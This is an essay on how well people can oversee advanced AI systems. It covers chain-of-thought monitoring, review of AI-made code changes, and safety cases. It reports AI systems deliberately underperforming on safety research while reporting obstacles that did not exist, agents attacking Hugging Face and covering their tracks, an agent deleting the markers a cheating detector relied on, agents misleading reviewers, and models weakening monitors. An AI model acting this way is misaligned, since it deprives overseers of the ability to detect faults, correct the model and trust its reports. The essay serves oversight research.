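A new design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which refines a stretch of text over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. A monitor did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma, an ordinary model, even though the diffusion model's chains of thought were shorter. But DiffusionGemma did not misbehave in the only available outcome test, so the comparison does not show whether a monitor would notice if it did.

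By late 2026, at least one leading model, Astra, was doing part of its reasoning in numbers. It still writes a chain of thought that people can read.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on both models, and the system card attributes most of the difference to Astra writing shorter chains of thought and more often writing none or almost none.

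Much of the gap closed when the testers compared chains of the same length, but in a few tests it did not. In one, the testers added a patient's opinion to a medical question, and Astra's answers shifted towards that opinion. Its written reasoning looked like an independent medical argument, so the monitor was unlikely to detect the influence. In another, which used programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra often described a way around the rules as routine code cleanup.

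OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their chains of thought when told to, for instance by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to remove evidence from it, but these are different skills, so the 60.9% is not the chance that Astra could hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test.

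OpenAI does not know why control increased. It is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause it, and "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought during training. Outsiders cannot check these judgments, and they do not rule out indirect pressure. Korbak and colleagues had warned that even if graders see only the answers, rewarding good-looking answers may still affect the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both.

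One clue is that control rose together with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing anything. According to the news site Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol could do it only with problems that would take about a tenth as long. A task therefore has to be harder than before to require a written chain of thought, and a plan that Sol would have had to write out might not appear in Astra's text.

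Reassuringly, the card reports no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. If a task is hard enough to require written steps, those steps still seem recognizable. Most of the worrying results also come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor, although in one test merely telling it about a monitor made it write less.

The company released Astra partly because it seemed better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the company's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that is harder to monitor would also get fewer flags. To use invented figures, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra.

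A later finding suggests that this concern arises in practice. When OpenAI's researchers gave Astra safety research to do, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then tested it on matched programming tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when they described the task as capabilities research, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. In the blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes OpenAI's account, thezvi notes that telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

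In most of the original sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment. The researchers have no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, though one of them, Marcus Williams, suggested that it finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Whether or not the underperformance was strategic, the people reading Astra's reasoning had to discover the problem from its work.

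OpenAI said in September that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the new model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests. Monitors that also see the model's actions may still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

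### What investigators learned after the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then investigated with help from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave.

Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the agents had tried to cover their tracks. Their actions were therefore an incomplete guide to what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece the events together. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's inquiry, said that this would have been much harder without those transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce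 la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

The written reasoning was especially useful for working out why the agents had acted as they did. After examining both the agents' reasoning and their behavior, METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Those two motives could lead to very similar actions but call for different remedies. Developers can store the answers elsewhere if agents want to steal them, but if agents want to know how the scoring works, developers also have to ask why their training made that so attractive.

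The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra show the same advantage. In simulated security exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets it was not supposed to touch. A list of its actions could not have shown whether it had overlooked the limits of the exercise. In one group of runs that the institute examined, its chain of thought showed that it had considered those limits every time and had often gone ahead anyway. The institute could not tell to what extent Astra did this because it suspected that the exercise was a simulation.

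In July, the record helped people understand the attack afterward but did not prevent it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work, with alerts to people who can stop it. The agents in the attack were older models, and investigators might have far less to read after a similar attack by a model that writes less.

### The three conditions of 2001

Yudkowsky's cheap flight recorder would work only if an AI's wish to hide something appeared in the record in time and people with trusted tools could recognize it.

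Only reasoning that a model has to write down is sure to be visible. A long plan to deceive people would probably leave traces in Astra's chain of thought, since OpenAI found no sign that the model can disguise reasoning it needs, but a brief decision to underperform might leave none, as in most of the sessions on safety research. Earlier models had to write down more of their reasoning, and future models will write down less if they keep learning to do more without words.

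**Recognition** mostly holds for the text itself, since people can still read it and monitors catch far more with it than without it. But a wish to hide something is easy to miss when it is written as "tidying the code". The tools are a larger problem. Yudkowsky wanted people to develop them without any help from the AI, but OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra in its tests. Sol may share some of Astra's blind spots because the same company trained both.

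Many outsiders can't see models' reasoning, so they can't use any tool to inspect it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days but couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that companies show chains of thought to the public. They feared that companies would then train models to write reasoning that looks safe, making the reasoning less useful to everyone.

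When a model writes its plan before acting, a monitor can stop the action if it reads the plan quickly enough. The model can't remove the plan from the record if the software stores each token somewhere the model can't reach. But a model can also hide something by never writing it, and it can make that choice in its activations before the first word appears. Any record of the text would come too late to catch that, so people would need a tool that reads the activations.

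## Reviewing the changes that AI systems make

An AI can leave its reasons for a change out of its written reasoning, but people can still compare the versions before and after the change. How much they learn depends on whether the AI changed code, a training recipe or a network's weights.

### What a reviewer can see

Programmers usually review code as a "diff", a list of the lines that a change removes and adds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) includes several diffs in which an AI agent edited its own tools. In one, the agent removed a command that overwrote a whole file and added one that replaces a single passage, but only if that passage occurs exactly once. It also wrote tests for the new command. A programmer could follow the whole change in a few minutes.

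A reviewer could not tell from the diff whether the agent would now write better programs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tool that looks useful may confuse an agent, depending on the task and on how its language model was trained. They had to run the new version to see whether it wrote better programs.

A change to a training recipe can be even shorter and harder to judge. Suppose a bank is training a chatbot, and the training program scores each answer as

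accuracy + *w* × friendliness.

Suppose a chatbot's answers are scored during training as accuracy plus *w* times friendliness, and an AI proposes raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.6. When a customer with no chance of a loan asks about applying, an honest answer gets 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for friendliness, while a misleading but encouraging one gets 0.6 and 0.9. At the old weight, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05, but at the new weight it loses by 1.12 to 1.14, so training would now favor the misleading answer. The reviewer sees only that one digit has changed, and to predict the effect she would have to know which answers the chatbot will try during training and how the program will rate them.

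If the AI produces new weights, a reviewer can't learn anything useful by reading a diff against the old ones. She has to test the new model or examine its activations, and what she learned about the old weights may no longer apply.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but relies on test results instead of proofs. Each of its agents consists of ordinary code wrapped around a language model. The code contains the agent's instructions, its tools and the order in which it works, and the agent can rewrite all of this. The language model stays the same. The system begins with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

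1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

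After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped with a newer language model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both agents, the original solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

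In another version, the original agent made every change. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement. However, people set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change them.

### The agent that removed the evidence

The agents' language model sometimes wrote out a command and made up the result without running anything when its input was very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Programming scores did not measure this fault directly.

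Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating tool use. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding this and up to one more for actually using tools each time.

Agent 96 in the archive partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry. It had stopped adding the markers to the log, although its instructions told it not to change them. The detector then had no markers to find, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

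The diff replaces the markers with another way of recording the same information, and a comment in the code describes this as using a "structured format instead of text markers". This does not look like cheating, and a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might have approved it as an improvement.

The group had hidden the scoring code from the agents because agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding it protected the detector but not the markers it depended on, which the agents' own code produced. Lenat's group had a similar problem with H59, which altered the records that Eurisko used to rate its rules.

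### What a record of ancestors adds

Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers caught this cheating quickly because they could trace every change. Judged by its score alone, agent 114 would have looked like their best agent, but the record of changes let them find and read the change that had produced the score.

Having only two changes to read helped. When an agent has a longer ancestry, people can find the change that caused a fault by testing old versions. Suppose a fault appears in a line of 1,000 versions and stays in every later one. They can test version 500. If it has the fault, they test version 250, and if not, version 750. Each test halves the number of versions left, so about ten tests will find the change responsible. They can then use the record to find every other agent that inherited the fault. This search works only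 if they have a test that reveals the fault, and in this case the agent had disabled the test.

The archive is also an incomplete history because it leaves out agents that lost the ability to edit code. People could read it because the agents changed only code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could retrain their own language models. The archive would then hold successive sets of weights, and nobody could find a missing marker by reading them.

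Some later systems are harder to review. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Live-SWE-Agent* changes its own tools while it is working on a task. A reviewer therefore has no natural pause between versions. The survey also describes Gödel Agent, which uses "monkey patching" to replace parts of its program while it runs. Someone who compared only the program's files could miss such a change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine stays closer to the original and guides its search by measuring how productive a whole branch of the family tree is.

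*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents, another successor, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A fault in that procedure could affect every later change, so reviewers have to check both the procedure and the changes it produces.

### When changes outnumber reviewers' hours

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run lasted about two weeks and produced 80 new agents for its developers to review. AI companies have far more changes to review. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the code regardless of its value. In one month, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a single engineer, who estimated that they would have taken a person four years.

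Suppose a team's reviewers have 100 hours a week and spend half an hour on each change, so they can review 200 changes a week. One change in 100 contains a serious fault, and reviewers catch 90% of the faults in the changes they review. The table shows what happens if the number of changes keeps doubling while the reviewers' hours stay fixed.

| Changes a week | Share reviewed | Faults | Faults caught | Faults missed |
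|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 50% | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 800 | 25% | 8 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 16 | 1.8 | 14.2 |

When the number of changes first doubles, reviewers miss 11 times as many faults. They work as hard and as well as before, but they have no time to review any of the additional changes.

The team could miss fewer faults by choosing which changes to review. Suppose 80 of the 400 changes look risky and contain three of the four faults. If the team reviews all 80 and uses its remaining time on 120 of the others, it will miss about one fault a week instead of 2.2. But this depends on someone recognizing the risky changes, and agent 114's change looked like it only affected formatting.

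### What happened at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others can review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

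Developers who took up AI early were already unusually productive, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which the data support but cannot prove.

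The company as a whole reached its target in the tenth month. It had also grown, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

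The next table applies these percentages to a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 390 | about 650 |
| Without one | 610 | about 2,450 |
| With no human review at all | 110 | about 990 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

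A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

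They would probably also miss the kind of fault that matters most in self-modification. People undo a change when they notice that something has stopped working, but Agent 114's change raised its score, so anyone watching only for failures would have had no reason to undo it.

This was one company, which sold ordinary business software and did not limit its staff's use of AI tools. He and colleagues regard its gain in output as an upper bound, not an average. Reviewers could face more pressure at an AI company, where staff spend more of their work directing AI.

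### AI systems as inspectors

Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When tested on old changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had missed. In the example of the 400 weekly changes, catching a third of the missed faults would reduce their number from 2.2 to about 1.5. To bring it back down to 0.2, an automated reviewer would have to catch 91% of them.

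The trial also provides little evidence of how well a model reviews its own code. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the code. A model that finds people's mistakes may be worse at finding the kinds it makes itself.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems both make changes and inspect them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their results.

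For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. For three tests, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that achieved 60%, 60% and 0% would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not make up for ignoring one test by doing well on the others.

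For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

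In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This comes close to an AI helping make its successor safer, although the trial covered only the ten faults.

The agents produced far too many methods for people to rerun, so the project checked them in several ways:

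- **A description in advance.** Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change after seeing the results.
- **A review of the code.** One AI monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts in the code, and another checked that the code did what the paper described.
- **A fixed approval.** Approval applied to one exact version. If an agent edited its code, it had to apply again.
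- **Separate test data.** The computer's operating system kept the final test out of the agents' reach.

Another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' chains of thought, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to include something close to forbidden test material and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

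The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If the monitor caught only half of it, the true figure would be nearly 5%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitors that approved the code also ran on Opus 4.8, the same model they were checking.

### Who inspects the inspector

If people rely on an AI to inspect changes, they need a reason to trust it. They could have a second AI inspect the first, but then they would need a reason to trust the second, and adding more inspectors would only repeat the problem.

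Using more copies of the same model to inspect changes does not help much. Suppose a model misses 10 of every 100 faults, eight because it cannot recognize faults of that kind and two by chance. A second copy would probably catch the two, but every additional copy would miss the same eight.

This problem can arise even if no AI is dishonest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a series of AI agents that each help make the next one safe. Much of this work has no clear test of success, so the agents could produce research that persuades everyone, including themselves, but contains a serious mistake. People would then trust an unsafe successor and see no reason to stop.

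The chain has to end in something people can check for themselves. This could be a checker simple enough for a person to understand completely. For example, a program that compares two files can confirm that the code about to run is the code a reviewer approved, though not whether the reviewer was right to approve it. Such a checker can also fail if its input has been tampered with, as the missing markers showed, so people have to protect the input as well as the checker.

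A different model could also inspect the changes. If it too misses 10 faults in 100, but shares only two of the first model's eight blind spots, the two models together will miss only slightly more than two of the 100 faults. Nobody knows in advance how many blind spots two models share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and they may have helped to write each other's tools. Yudkowsky's 2001 demand for tools that the AI had never touched would rule out most available inspectors.

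People can check a random sample of the changes that an AI inspector approved. If they closely examine 300 and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved changes are faulty. That still allows up to 100 faulty changes in 10,000. Spot checks work better against repeated sabotage than against a single act. If people examine a random 5% of changes and an AI has sabotaged 20, there is a 64% chance that they examine at least one of the sabotaged changes. If it has sabotaged only one, the chance is 5%.

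These checks can be combined. A simple program could make sure nobody bypasses the review, two different models could read every change, and people could read a random sample plus any changes the models disagree on. People should probably also review every change to the review system itself, because a fault there could hide many others. Such changes should be rare enough for people to read them all.

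### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, a method that makers of dangerous technology have long used. A safety case is an organized argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

A safety argument made just before release may come too late, because an AI system can do harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as part of development.

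In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before training runs. A month earlier, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI was then delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, and it let the run go ahead on August 28.

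A safety case for training cannot rely on tests of the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet. A developer planning a 60-day run could instead argue that the model will have no internet access, that staff will test a saved copy every five days, and that they will stop the run if a copy fails. An inspector can check these arrangements before the run starts, but can't check a claim that the finished model will be honest. Because the model could become dangerous up to five days before the next test, the developer would also have to show that barriers such as the lack of internet access would contain it for that long.

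### Outside evaluators and legal duties

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could see proposed changes, training recipes and the results of automated reviews early enough to object. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve future AI would give its evaluators time to do this.

How much the public learns will depend on the terms of the evaluator's access, since the company may redact her evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's in October. An evaluator who is allowed to see everything but publish little can still warn the company, but everyone else has to trust her judgment and the company's account of how it responded.

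The law so far covers only part of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said it was meant to show how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", the risks that arise when a model used only inside the company gets around human oversight. But self-modification would happen mostly inside the company, before any release. The framework is also the company's own description of its work, so an outside audit would have to test it.

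In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in September that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Until then, it would support state laws.

A legally required audit could give outsiders more than a company's promise that it reviews changes properly, if the auditor can see the full record of changes, including rejected ones, and choose which to examine. If the company chooses, the auditor can judge only how well the company reviewed the changes it selected.
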